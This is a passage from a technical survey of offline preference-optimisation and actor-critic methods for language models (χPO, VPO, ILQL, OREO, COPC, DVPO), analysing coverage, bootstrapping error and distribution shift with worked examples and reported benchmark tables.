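$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\kappa(\pi)}-\beta\,\kappa(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

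for every policy, however badly covered. With a well-chosen $\beta$, χPO satisfies the following guarantee against any comparison policy $\pi'$, with probability at least $1-\zeta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\lesssim\;G\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa(\pi')\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

The data need to cover only the comparison policy. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class $\Pi$ that contains the optimum of the new objective, and implied rewards that differ by at most $G$ between any two responses. The best $\beta$ also depends on $\kappa(\pi')$, which is unknown in practice.

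Putting $\phi$ into the DRO residual would not by itself fix the three-response example. At $V=2$ the fit would still be perfect, and C would get a probability of 0.84. The implied reward of C would then exceed that of B by 7.6, so the assumption about $G$ excludes this policy. A learned value removes some of the protection that χPO gets from comparing two responses, and an explicit limit has to replace it.

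Huang and colleagues tested both methods on a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| Passes through the data | DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | χPO, $\beta=0.05$ | DPO, $\beta=0.005$ | χPO, $\beta=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% | 3.4% | 52.8% |
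| 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 0.5% | 51.6% |

DPO and χPO do not differ significantly at the standard setting of one pass and $\beta=0.05$. With more training or a weaker penalty, DPO gets much worse, while χPO mostly maintains its performance. These figures come from final checkpoints, so a late decline is visible. DPO's policy also moves further from the reference than χPO's, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of missing responses from ordinary overfitting through repeated passes.

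### Two kinds of error when other models wrote the data

The assumption that the reference policy wrote the data matters a great deal. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, drop it, which leaves two gaps to deal with: one between the data and the learned policy, and another between the data and the initial model. They then distinguish two errors that sparse data can cause, which they call types of reward hacking:

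- In Type I, a poor response with little data looks good by chance, and the policy adopts it.
- In Type II, a good response with little data looks bad by chance, and the policy abandons it, even if the initial model already preferred it.

A single comparison can be enough to mislead training, because under the Bradley–Terry model a response whose reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time. Rashidinejad and Tian construct cases with three responses in which the data cover the best ones well, yet DPO, IPO and χPO (the last for $\beta\le1/3$) lose more than 0.15 in reward with a probability of at least about 10%. For Type II reward hacking, they construct a case where the initial model is already the best policy available and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least about 10%. These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem, which covers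 only data from the initial model.

Noisy scores can cause both errors in DRO too. If C appears in the log once with a mistaken thumbs-up, the fitted optimum gives it a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.12, and a mistaken thumbs-down does the reverse. The effect is moderate at $\tau=1$, but a lower temperature magnifies it exponentially.

### Pessimism and what it gives up

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO) implements pessimism, or caution about whatever the data leave uncertain, without estimating the uncertainty explicitly. When fitting a reward model, VPO adds a penalty proportional to the highest regularised objective that any policy could reach under that model. If two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, VPO chooses the one with the lower penalty. The "value" in its name refers to a property of the reward model, and VPO trains no critic.

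But for a single prompt, the best attainable objective is exactly the soft value, so DRO could do something similar by adding $\alpha V(x)$ to the loss. The best-fitting value then drops by $\alpha$, and the policy gradient gains the imitation term described earlier. In the three-response example, adding this term with a very small $\alpha$ gives $V=0.397$, the lowest value that allows a perfect fit, and eliminates C.

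VPO's final loss also contains an imitation term, but it imitates a "calibration" distribution that the user chooses. Two natural choices are the preferred responses in the data and the reference policy. The table shows how much this choice can matter in the three-response example. It compares the KL-regularised objective of perfect fits selected by a slight preference for either the logged responses or the reference policy's responses.

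| | Probability of C | Objective if C earns 0 | Objective if C earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Perfect fit closest to the data | 0 | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| Perfect fit closest to the reference policy | 0.20 | 0.496 | 0.696 |
| Optimal policy | 0.12 or 0.27 | 0.523 | 0.709 |

Eliminating C is slightly worse than not training if C is bad, and much worse if C is good (a Type II error). Pessimistic methods are usually guaranteed only to match the best policy that the data cover, which may be worse than the initial model. Staying close to the reference policy instead leaves C at its original probability and does well in both cases. This requires fresh responses from the reference policy, but they don't need scores and can all be generated before training.

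The approach depends on a trustworthy reference policy, and its general guarantees are limited. VPO's offline theorem gives an error bound of order $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons, but only for reward models that are linear in fixed features. One term in the bound depends on how well the data cover the learned policy. If the data never vary in some feature direction, the available bound on that term grows with $N$, so the theorem may not limit the error. Huang and colleagues prove that adding an imitation term to DPO does not achieve single-policy coverage in general, unless the policy class has a convexity property that language models lack.

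VPO's offline experiments used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. DPO's accuracy fell as training continued, while VPO's held steady on all three models. But the training data paired each correct answer with every wrong option, so the experiments did not test what happens when responses are missing from the data.

### Learning a value function from whole-response scores

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyses a method that learns a value function. Each sequence has $H$ steps, each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the log records only a noisy total of these rewards. For text, each step would be a token.

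Their algorithm, OPAC, starts with a random policy and alternates two steps. In the first, it chooses a per-step reward model and a critic together. The rewards have to add up to the recorded totals, and the critic's values have to be consistent with those rewards from one step to the next. Among the pairs that roughly meet both conditions, OPAC prefers a critic that credits the current policy with little advantage over the logged actions, which is the pessimistic part. In the second step, it makes actions with higher critic values more likely. The final policy is a random choice among all the policies from the run, and with enough iterations it satisfies

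$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}[r]=\tilde O\!\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the total reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the class without a KL penalty, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on $H$ and $n$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, one needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ sequences, whereas the known lower bound with a separate score for each step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Preferences between two sequences give the same leading rate, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

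So joint learning of a critic from whole-response scores can be efficient with only single-policy coverage. For language, the difficulty is $\kappa_{sa}$, the largest ratio of the best policy's frequency to the data's for any state and action. In a text model the state is everything written so far, so at the last token this is the ratio for the whole response. In the earlier example with a 60–40 split at each token, it reaches $1.2^{200}$, or about $7\times10^{15}$. The rate is polynomial in $H$ only when $\kappa_{sa}$ is too.

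The amount of data needed also depends on the form of the score. Ren and Xie prove that if a sequence succeeds only when every step does, as in a proof that a single error invalidates, learning can require a number of sequences exponential in $H$, even when $\kappa_{sa}$ is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound implies that at least 262,144 sequences are needed to come within 1/8 of the best success rate. Almost all of the sequences in their construction fail, and a failure gives almost no information about which steps were wrong.

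OPAC also differs from DRO-V in that it solves for a new critic after each policy change. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover two networks that take gradient steps at the same time. OPAC also assumes that the critic class can represent the one-step update of any of its members, for every policy and every candidate reward. It needs this assumption because it uses bootstrapping, in which the value at one step depends on the critic's own estimate at the next, including estimates for tokens that the log never contains.

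## Token-level value functions and errors that spread

Ren and Xie's critic estimates a value at every step of a sequence, whereas DRO-V's critic estimates one value per prompt. Token-level values are attractive for long answers because a single score gives little information about which of several hundred tokens contributed to it. They also allow bootstrapping, through which an error at one token can spread to others.

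### How an error reaches earlier tokens

Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus all tokens before position $t$, $a_t$ for the token at that position, and $r_t$ for its reward, which is usually zero until the last token. A token-level critic $V(s_t)$ estimates the reward still to come. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves $V(s_t)$ towards the target $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$, where the discount $\gamma$ is usually 1 for language models. The gap between the target and the current estimate is the TD residual,

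$$D_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The policy update needs an advantage, which measures how much better things went after a token than the critic predicted. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard actor-critic method in online RLHF, computes it by generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{j\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}D_j,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

Take $\gamma=1$ and suppose the value at one later prefix, $s_k$, is too high by $\delta$. That value appears in $D_{k-1}$ with a plus sign and in $D_k$ with a minus sign, so most of the error cancels. The advantage at position $t$ is still too high by

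$$\lambda^{k-1-t}(1-\lambda)\,\delta.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the error in $V(s_k)$ affects only the token immediately before $s_k$. At $\lambda=0.95$ about 3% of it reaches the advantage ten tokens earlier. If all later values in a long response are too high by the same amount, nearly all of that amount reaches $\hat A_t$, because the small shares add up. At $\lambda=1$ the later values cancel, and the advantage is the remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$.

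PPO usually trains the critic towards $V(s_t)+\hat A_t$, so the weights used to compute $\hat A_t$ also determine how errors spread within the critic. Suppose a response has four tokens, $\lambda=0$, and the value before the last token is 0.5 too high. A full TD update corrects that value using the actual score, but the same update passes the error to the value one token earlier. After four updates, the error has passed through every earlier prefix and disappeared, because the log contains the outcome needed to correct it.

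### Overestimated actions and the classic offline failure

Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and trains it towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers all actions, including those that never follow $s'$ in the data, and for these the network can only extrapolate. Suppose the true value of every token is 0.5 and the log contains one of 1,000 possible tokens at each position. Suppose also that the network's estimate for each other token equals its estimate for the logged one plus an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.1. The errors average to zero, but the largest estimate at the last position will be about 0.82. This becomes the target one token earlier, where the largest estimate is about 1.15. Ten tokens from the end it is about 3.7, even if no response can earn more than 1.

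A policy that follows these estimates chooses exactly the actions whose values are most inflated, and offline training never tries them out.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) attributes the failure of existing methods on fixed data to "extrapolation error", because they select actions by estimated value without considering the estimate's accuracy. Its remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), uses a generative model of the data to propose likely actions and chooses only among those. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and Fu (2019) showed that the error accumulates as it passes from one target to the next. Their method also restricts which actions the target may use. They tested it on simulated continuous-control tasks, with data that included random behaviour and poor demonstrations.

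*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared algorithms on Atari games using data from a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than both an online Q-learning agent and the policy that generated the data. A version of BCQ for discrete actions did better than all the existing algorithms. The algorithms with the best scores also had stable value estimates. This fits the explanation, but a correlation across algorithms can't establish it.

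Response-level DRO does not bootstrap. Its value function is trained toward $r-\tau\ell_\theta$, which contains a logged score and a log-ratio computed exactly from the two language models, but no second value estimate. DRO also never estimates the value of an unlogged response, so it can't select one because of an inflated estimate. The classic failure therefore does not carry over unchanged. Unlogged responses can still gain probability, but the reason is that DRO's loss places no limit on them.

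### ILQL learns values without training an actor

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, kept bootstrapping but removed the maximum over unlogged tokens. Their method, ILQL, learns both $Q$ and $V$ at every token. The loss for $Q$ is the ordinary squared error,

$$\big(r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2,$$

while $V$ has an asymmetric one,

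$$\big|q-\mathbf 1[u<0]\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=\hat Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t),$$

where $\hat Q$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$. At $q=0.5$, $V$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the logged tokens. As $q$ approaches 1, errors from underestimation cost more, and $V$ rises towards the best logged token. For example, if a fraction $p$ of the logged tokens at some prefix have $\hat Q=1$ and the rest have $\hat Q=0$, the minimum is at

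$$V=\frac{qp}{qp+(1-q)(1-p)}.$$

With $q=0.9$, a good token that appears half the time gives $V=0.9$, and one that appears 10% of the time gives $V=0.5$. So ILQL moves towards the best behaviour in the data, but rare good tokens raise $V$ less. No target contains an estimate for an unlogged token.

Two further safeguards act on $Q$. ILQL trains two estimates and uses the lower of their slow copies as $\hat Q$. It also adds a cross-entropy term that raises the $Q$ of the logged token relative to all others. The second safeguard matters at generation time, when the policy does have to evaluate every token. That policy is

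$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\hat\mu(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is a language model fine-tuned on all the data. (Snell and colleagues write the multiplier $1/\tau$ as $\beta$.) This has the form of the optimal KL-regularised policy with $\hat\mu$ as the reference. No actor is trained, and since the value estimates never depend on a learned policy, the feedback between policy and value that DRO-V allows cannot arise.

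Snell and colleagues also tried training an actor from the finished value estimates by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates logged tokens with weights $e^{(Q-V)/\tau}$. They tested both approaches on a dialogue game in which the model asks questions to identify an image and loses points if the answers are yes or no. With the best settings the two scored similarly, −5.57 for ILQL and −5.96 for AWR, but AWR's score varied much more across settings, with a standard deviation of 2.82 compared with 0.46 for ILQL. They suspect that the exponential weights make the gradients noisy. So an actor can be hard to train on offline value estimates even when it has no influence on them, and instability in an actor-critic method is not always evidence that the actor and critic are interfering with each other. All these models were GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards.

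### OREO trains both networks at every prefix

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, took the opposite course with OREO, which trains policy and value jointly but without bootstrapping. Their starting point is the consistency equation of Nachum and colleagues, with the KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus,

$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})=r_t-\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

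Adding these equations from position $t$ to the end removes all later values. With $R_t$ for the remaining reward and $\ell_i$ for the log-ratio of the $i$-th token, the residual is

$$e_t=R_t-V_\varphi(s_t)-\tau\sum_{i\ge t}\ell_i.$$

At $t=0$ this is exactly the DRO residual. The value loss is the average of $e_t^2$ over the $T$ positions in the response, and the policy gradient is

$$-\frac{2\tau}{T}\sum_t e_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

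plus the gradient of a KL penalty. Each token's update uses only the residual from its own prefix, because the policy loss treats later log-ratios as constants. Without this step, a token's update would add up the residuals of all earlier prefixes as well, and late tokens would tend to get larger updates. The step has a cost, though. The policy and value updates are in general no longer gradients of a single loss, so the argument that small enough steps always reduce DRO-V's loss does not apply to OREO.

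A value error has the same kind of effect in OREO as in DRO, but at each prefix separately. In DRO, a single value error pushes every token of a logged response in the same direction. In OREO, errors can differ in sign across prefixes and partly cancel, or be concentrated at prefixes that few logged responses share.

The KL penalty compares the full next-token distributions of the policy and the reference at each logged prefix. It therefore limits the probability of tokens missing from the log, unlike the plain DRO loss, but has no direct effect at prefixes outside the log. Wang and colleagues say the penalty helps stabilise training but report no run without it. Their closest comparison is with Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), a similar method without the penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with OREO solved 77.3% of GSM8K and 52.5% of MATH problems, against 75.1% and 49.4%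 with DQO. Wang and colleagues had to reimplement DQO, and the methods differ in other ways too, so the penalty alone can't be assumed to explain the gap.

The main results compare OREO with methods that have no value network. Rejection sampling here means fine-tuning on the correct answers only.

| | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 7B model | MATH, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5% | 47.5% | 82.9% | 46.8% |
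| Rejection sampling | 74.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 47.2% |
| DPO | 74.4% | 49.2% | 82.4% | 47.2% |
| KTO | 73.4% | 48.3% | 82.5% | 46.9% |
| OREO | 77.3% | 52.5% | 85.9% | 49.2% |

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, OREO succeeded on 79.1% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 68.7% for rejection sampling. Joint training on fixed data evidently worked here, but the conditions were mild because the data were close to the policy and each prompt had several scored responses. For the 1.5B model, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem, apparently from the starting model itself, and trained on them for one pass.

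Wang and colleagues also tested a response-level version of OREO, whose policy loss is the DRO loss plus the KL penalty. It did worse than the token-level version, even with the penalty weight tuned separately. They attribute this to credit assignment, because a single residual for the whole response doesn't show which tokens were decisive. This is the closest there is to a direct test of DRO-V against a token-level alternative, and the alternative did better, at least in mathematics.

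They also provide rare evidence about the quality of a jointly learned value. In one example, an incorrect step lowered the value from 0.816 to 0.385. Using the values to choose among partial solutions raised accuracy by 17.9% relative to ordinary decoding on 500 MATH problems. The learned values therefore contain useful information, but choosing among partial solutions to one problem only requires the values to be in the right order. If every value were too high by 0.3, the choice would be the same, but the policy update would be biased at every prefix.

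### A critic fitted to logged returns learns the value of μ

Removing bootstrapping leaves another error. Many critics predict the average final reward after each prefix. When the continuations come from $\mu$, they estimate the value of $\mu$, which can be very different from the value of the current policy.

Suppose the next token decides whether an answer is right, and $\mu$ picks the right token 20% of the time while the current policy picks it 80% of the time. A critic fitted to the log gives the prefix before that token a value of 0.2, so the update gives a success an advantage of 0.8 instead of 0.2, the correct advantage for the current policy.

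At earlier tokens the error can reverse the sign of the update. Suppose the previous token leads either to this prefix or to another from which both policies succeed half the time. The logged returns are higher on the second branch (0.5 against 0.2), but the current policy does better on the first (0.8 against 0.5). The update then lowers the probability of the branch where the current policy does better. Even perfectly accurate logged returns would not correct this, because they measure how well $\mu$ finished the answer, not how well the current policy would.

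Snell and colleagues illustrate the same problem with film reviews. In their example, most reviews that begin "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the best reviews also begin that way. A critic that learns the value of the average continuation scores "The movie was" higher, so following it never leads to the best reviews. Bootstrapping from the better continuations can lead to them, which is the reason for accepting its risks. The table compares ILQL with a "single-step" critic, which learns only the value of the behavior in the data, on three versions of the image-guessing game. Higher scores are better.

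| | Standard reward | Penalty for yes/no answers | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step critic | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered data | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Fine-tuning on all data | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

Under the standard reward, the data are already nearly optimal, and all four methods do about equally well. As the reward moves away from what the data contain, the single-step critic falls behind ILQL but still does much better than fine-tuning. It is also slightly less sensitive to its settings than ILQL, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The value of $\mu$ is thus a stable target that becomes less useful as the policy improves on the data.

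OREO and DRO-V avoid this error at the optimum, because the log-ratio in their target converts logged returns into the soft value, but they only partly avoid it during training. If the reference policy generated the data and succeeds from some prefix 20% of the time, the best value for the untrained policy is 0.2. At OREO's temperature of 0.03, the soft value is about 0.95, and reaching it requires the log-probability of each failed continuation to fall by about 32. One pass through the data is unlikely to lower it that much, and the KL penalty also limits how far it falls, so a trained OREO critic's estimate is probably between 0.2 and 0.95.

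### Policy errors and advantage errors interact

*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives how a critic that estimates the wrong policy's values combines with the other effects of distribution shift. It studies asynchronous training, in which some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so the data come from a recent but outdated copy of the policy and new data keep arriving. This is a milder problem than training on a fixed log, but the algebra applies to any $\mu$.

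Two quantities multiply each token's score function in the update. One is a weight $w_t$, which ideally equals the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\mu(a_t|s_t)$. The other is the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$, which ideally equals the current policy's advantage $A_t$. The error in their product splits into three parts:

$$w_t\hat A_t-\rho_tA_t=\underbrace{(w_t-\rho_t)A_t}_{\text{policy-side}}+\underbrace{\rho_t(\hat A_t-A_t)}_{\text{advantage-side}}+\underbrace{(w_t-\rho_t)(\hat A_t-A_t)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

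Multiplying this by each token's score function and then averaging over tokens and responses gives the bias of the whole update. The reference point is an approximation, since its prefixes still come from $\mu$.

The example above shows why the interaction matters. A successful token has a ratio of $0.8/0.2=4$ and a true advantage of 0.2, so it should contribute $4\times0.2=0.8$.

| | Weight × advantage | Policy-side | Advantage-side | Interaction | Total error |
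|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 × 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Correct the weight only | 4 × 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Correct the advantage only | 1 × 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Correct both | 4 × 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in the first row happen to cancel exactly because the success rates are 20% and 80%, but the table shows that correcting one error can make the update worse. In the third row, the error is also −0.6 for a failed token, as it would be with a baseline 0.6 too high. A baseline that is correct for the current policy therefore causes the same bias here as a wrong baseline does on logged responses.

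Hu and colleagues' method, COPC, corrects both. It sets the weight to zero when the ratio is outside a fixed interval, and it multiplies the later TD residuals in the advantage by ratios clipped to an interval. They prove that a critic trained on returns corrected in this way learns the value of a policy proportional to $\mu$ times the clipped ratio. Without correction, the critic learns the value of $\mu$, and with exact ratios it learns the value of the current policy. COPC's main experiments use the interval from 0.80 to 1.28. In the example, where the current policy's value is 0.80, this would raise the critic's value from 0.20 to only 0.29. Such a small correction suits slightly outdated data but would help little with a log from a very different model.

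The correction also brings back some bootstrapping. Hu and colleagues use $\gamma=\lambda=1$, at which later values normally cancel. These values no longer cancel when the residuals have different weights, so an error in a later value affects an earlier advantage in proportion to the difference between neighbouring weights, which is at most 0.48 with these limits.

Hu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a code tool and a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They trained the critic alone before training the policy.

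| Average accuracy | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.63% | 37.40% |
| Best earlier asynchronous method | 48.26% | 41.80% |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.11% | 40.80% |
| COPC | 50.29% | 44.57% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison. Outdated continuations lower performance by 2 to 4 points even after the weights have been controlled. On the search task, the version without the advantage correction also got much worse late in training, while full COPC stayed stable. However, the tables have no error estimates.

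Hu and colleagues tested the interaction by varying both intervals on the AIME 2025 problems. Widening the interval for the advantages improved accuracy when the interval for the weights was narrow, but reduced it when the interval for the weights was wide. The reversal occurred with data 8, 12 and 16 updates old. This is good evidence that the two corrections affect each other. The formula didn't predict which combination would work best, and Hu and colleagues present that part as a hypothesis.

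### When a few responses dominate the update

Distribution shift causes noise as well as bias. *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularization* (Islam, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) lists high-variance value estimates and over-optimism about unfamiliar states as the two main problems caused by a mismatch between data and policy. For language models, *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the noise that comes from importance weights. Its experiments used recent data, with whole-response ratios as weights and no critic.

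Their measure is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the batch size when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one response has nearly all the weight. If one of 16 responses has weight 8 and the others have 0.5, the effective sample size is about 3.5. The variance of the gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the effective sample size.

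Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with data up to 10 updates old, capping each importance weight at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. The policy then moved abruptly away from the one generating the data, and accuracy dropped sharply. They saw the same sequence with a smaller model on GSM8K, at a lag of 12 updates. So off-policy training of language models can collapse without a learned value function, and a collapse in an actor-critic run doesn't by itself show that the critic caused it.

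The order of events doesn't prove that noise caused the collapse, because the weights also become uneven when the policy has already moved far from the data. Huang and colleagues got better evidence by intervening. They reduced the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size and chose the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient. With both changes, training at a lag of 10 updates reached 71.6% on 500 held-out MATH problems, against 72.0% for training without lag, and took 92.8 GPU-hours instead of 134.4. Training also remained stable at a lag of 128 updates. These results make noise a plausible cause but don't settle the question, because smaller steps would also help against other causes of collapse.

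A fixed log can be much further from the policy than these data were. As the batch grows, the effective sample size divided by the batch size approaches $1/\kappa(\pi)$, where $\kappa$ is the coverage coefficient from the previous section. In the earlier 60–40 example, $\kappa$ is about 2,500 at 200 tokens, so 2,500 logged responses would be about as useful as one fresh response. DRO-V uses no importance weights, so it avoids this noise.

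## Learning the value function first and freezing it

If the value function is fully trained before policy training starts, the two networks cannot interfere with each other, but any error in the value function is permanent. Freezing is sound only if the chosen value function stays correct as the policy changes.

### Which value can stay fixed

The soft value $V^*$ doesn't change during training, because the reward, the reference policy and $\tau$ are fixed. Freezing $V$ at $V^*$ therefore makes the bias term in the DRO gradient zero from the first step and avoids the slow joint learning seen in the two-response example.

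A correct frozen value also helps with responses missing from the log. In the three-response example, freezing the value at $V^*$ gives the unlogged response C exactly its optimal probability. If several responses are missing, this determines only their total probability. But computing $V^*$ already requires a score for C.

A critic fitted to the logged rewards estimates the mean reward in the data, which can differ from the correct value. In the two-response example, a log with 10% A responses gives a value of 0.1. With the value frozen there, DRO learns a policy that chooses A 57% of the time instead of 73%. A log with 90% A responses gives 0.9, and the policy then chooses A 62% of the time. A jointly trained value would start from the same numbers but could then move to the correct one, 0.62, so in this example freezing the value does more harm than letting it change during training.

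PPO's critic estimates the current policy's expected reward from each prefix, so a frozen estimate is correct only for the policy it was fitted to.

### Decoupled Value Policy Optimization

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* freezes a pretrained critic. Its method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), replaces PPO's reward model and critic with a single "global value model", $Q_\phi(c,s_t,a_t)$, which estimates the final reward after adding token $a_t$ to prefix $s_t$. The extra input $c$ is a sample of question–answer pairs from a particular policy, which should indicate how capable that policy is. Ideally, one network could then evaluate many policies without retraining.

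The value model learns from logged responses by minimising the temporal-difference loss

$$\big(r_t+\gamma\,Q_\phi(c,s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-Q_\phi(c,s_t,a_t)\big)^2,$$

with $\gamma=1$ and no reward before the last token. The next token $a_{t+1}$ comes from the log, so the target never contains an estimate for an unlogged token. This avoids the inflated maxima of Q-learning. But it also means that $Q_\phi$ learns how well the logged models finish their answers, unless $c$ successfully tells it about another policy.

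DVPO then freezes $Q_\phi$ and trains the policy with PPO's clipped objective,

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),\qquad \hat A_t=Q_\phi(c,s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy of the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single round. The advantage is the frozen estimate with no baseline subtracted, although the theoretical analysis includes one.

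It is unclear how much the policy conditioning matters in practice. The paper lists only a prompt, a response and a score in its training records, and it reports no ablation of $c$. It also calls the value model "policy-agnostic", which is hard to reconcile with an estimate that should depend on $c$.

### DVPO still generates responses

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* describes DVPO in its abstract as free of "trajectory sampling", but DVPO's policy stage does generate new responses, which the frozen model evaluates. The paper's cost analysis lists the same amount of computation per prompt for generating responses in DVPO as in PPO, and its discussion of results describes DVPO as remaining on-policy, like PPO. DVPO is therefore offline only in its human feedback.

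DVPO's results are limited evidence about DRO-V because DVPO trains its policy on fresh responses. With fresh responses, the mean score is close to zero, so the coupling that distribution shift creates in DRO-V is nearly absent. DVPO has a different weakness, because its $Q_\phi$ is the only source of reward information during policy training. If $Q_\phi$ overestimates the value of some kind of new response, the policy will learn to produce more responses of that kind.

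The experiments used UltraFeedback, with 10,000 prompts for the policy stage. Two base models (Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B) first went through supervised fine-tuning, while the other two models (Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) were already instruction-tuned. For the instruction-tuned models, the existing reward model UltraRM scored the responses used to train the value model. Each cell below gives the scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks in which a language model compares answers.

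| | Llama 3.2 3B base | Llama 3 8B base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.4 / 8.2 | 10.3 / 9.8 | 12.6 / 17.1 | 20.6 / 34.4 |
| PPO | 13.5 / 11.5 | 11.7 / 11.1 | 19.4 / 19.6 | 36.3 / 35.0 |
| GRPO | 13.4 / 10.9 | 10.4 / 10.3 | 21.8 / 27.2 | 34.1 / 35.2 |
| DVPO | 15.1 / 12.3 | 11.8 / 11.3 | 24.7 / 27.4 | 39.2 / 42.6 |

DVPO has the highest score in every column, and it also beat DPO and ReMax, another method without a critic. On the 8B base model, it leads PPO by 0.1 and 0.2 points, which could easily be noise. DVPO also scored highest on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, with 7.72 against PPO's 7.55 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.01 raised DVPO's MT-Bench score to 8.50, so this one setting mattered more there than the choice between DVPO and PPO. The baselines ran with the same settings as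 DVPO, and there is no sign of a separate hyperparameter search for PPO.

DVPO is claimed to use 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time than PPO. The measured time savings are within the claimed range, at 31.7% per step for the 8B model and 43.5% for the 3B model. Memory use fell by 33.6% at 3B but only 23.4% at 8B. Most of the memory saving comes from not training a second network, which GRPO and ReMax also avoid. At 3B, ReMax used slightly less memory than DVPO.

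At 8B, the policy's reward peaked after about 800 training steps with DVPO and 1,250 with PPO. At 3B, it peaked after about 350 steps with DVPO and 600 with PPO. The paper describes this as faster and more stable convergence. The training curves support the claim about speed, but time to peak reward does not measure stability, and PPO was still improving when DVPO peaked. Comparing value errors during training would have been more informative.

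### What the equivalence lemma leaves out

DVPO's theoretical justification is that, with fixed preference data, training a reward model and then deriving values from it adds no information compared with training a value model directly. Its Lemma 3.1 makes three assumptions:

- The reward model's error is at most $\epsilon_R$ on every prefix and token in the dataset.
- On the same data, the values derived from the reward model and the pretrained $Q$ are both within $\epsilon_Q$ of $Q^\pi$, the policy's true token values.
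- No new rewards arrive during training.

According to the lemma, the difference between the policy gradients computed from the two sets of values goes to zero as $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ go to zero. The proof relies mainly on the triangle inequality, since two estimates close to the same quantity must be close to each other.

But the error bounds apply to the dataset, while the gradients average over prefixes and tokens generated by the current policy. The lemma therefore doesn't apply to states the policy reaches later unless the data already cover them. Suppose the value model has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the data. In the earlier 60–40 example with 200 tokens, the coverage coefficient is about 2,500, so the average error on the policy's own responses could be as large as $0.01\times\sqrt{2500}=0.5$.

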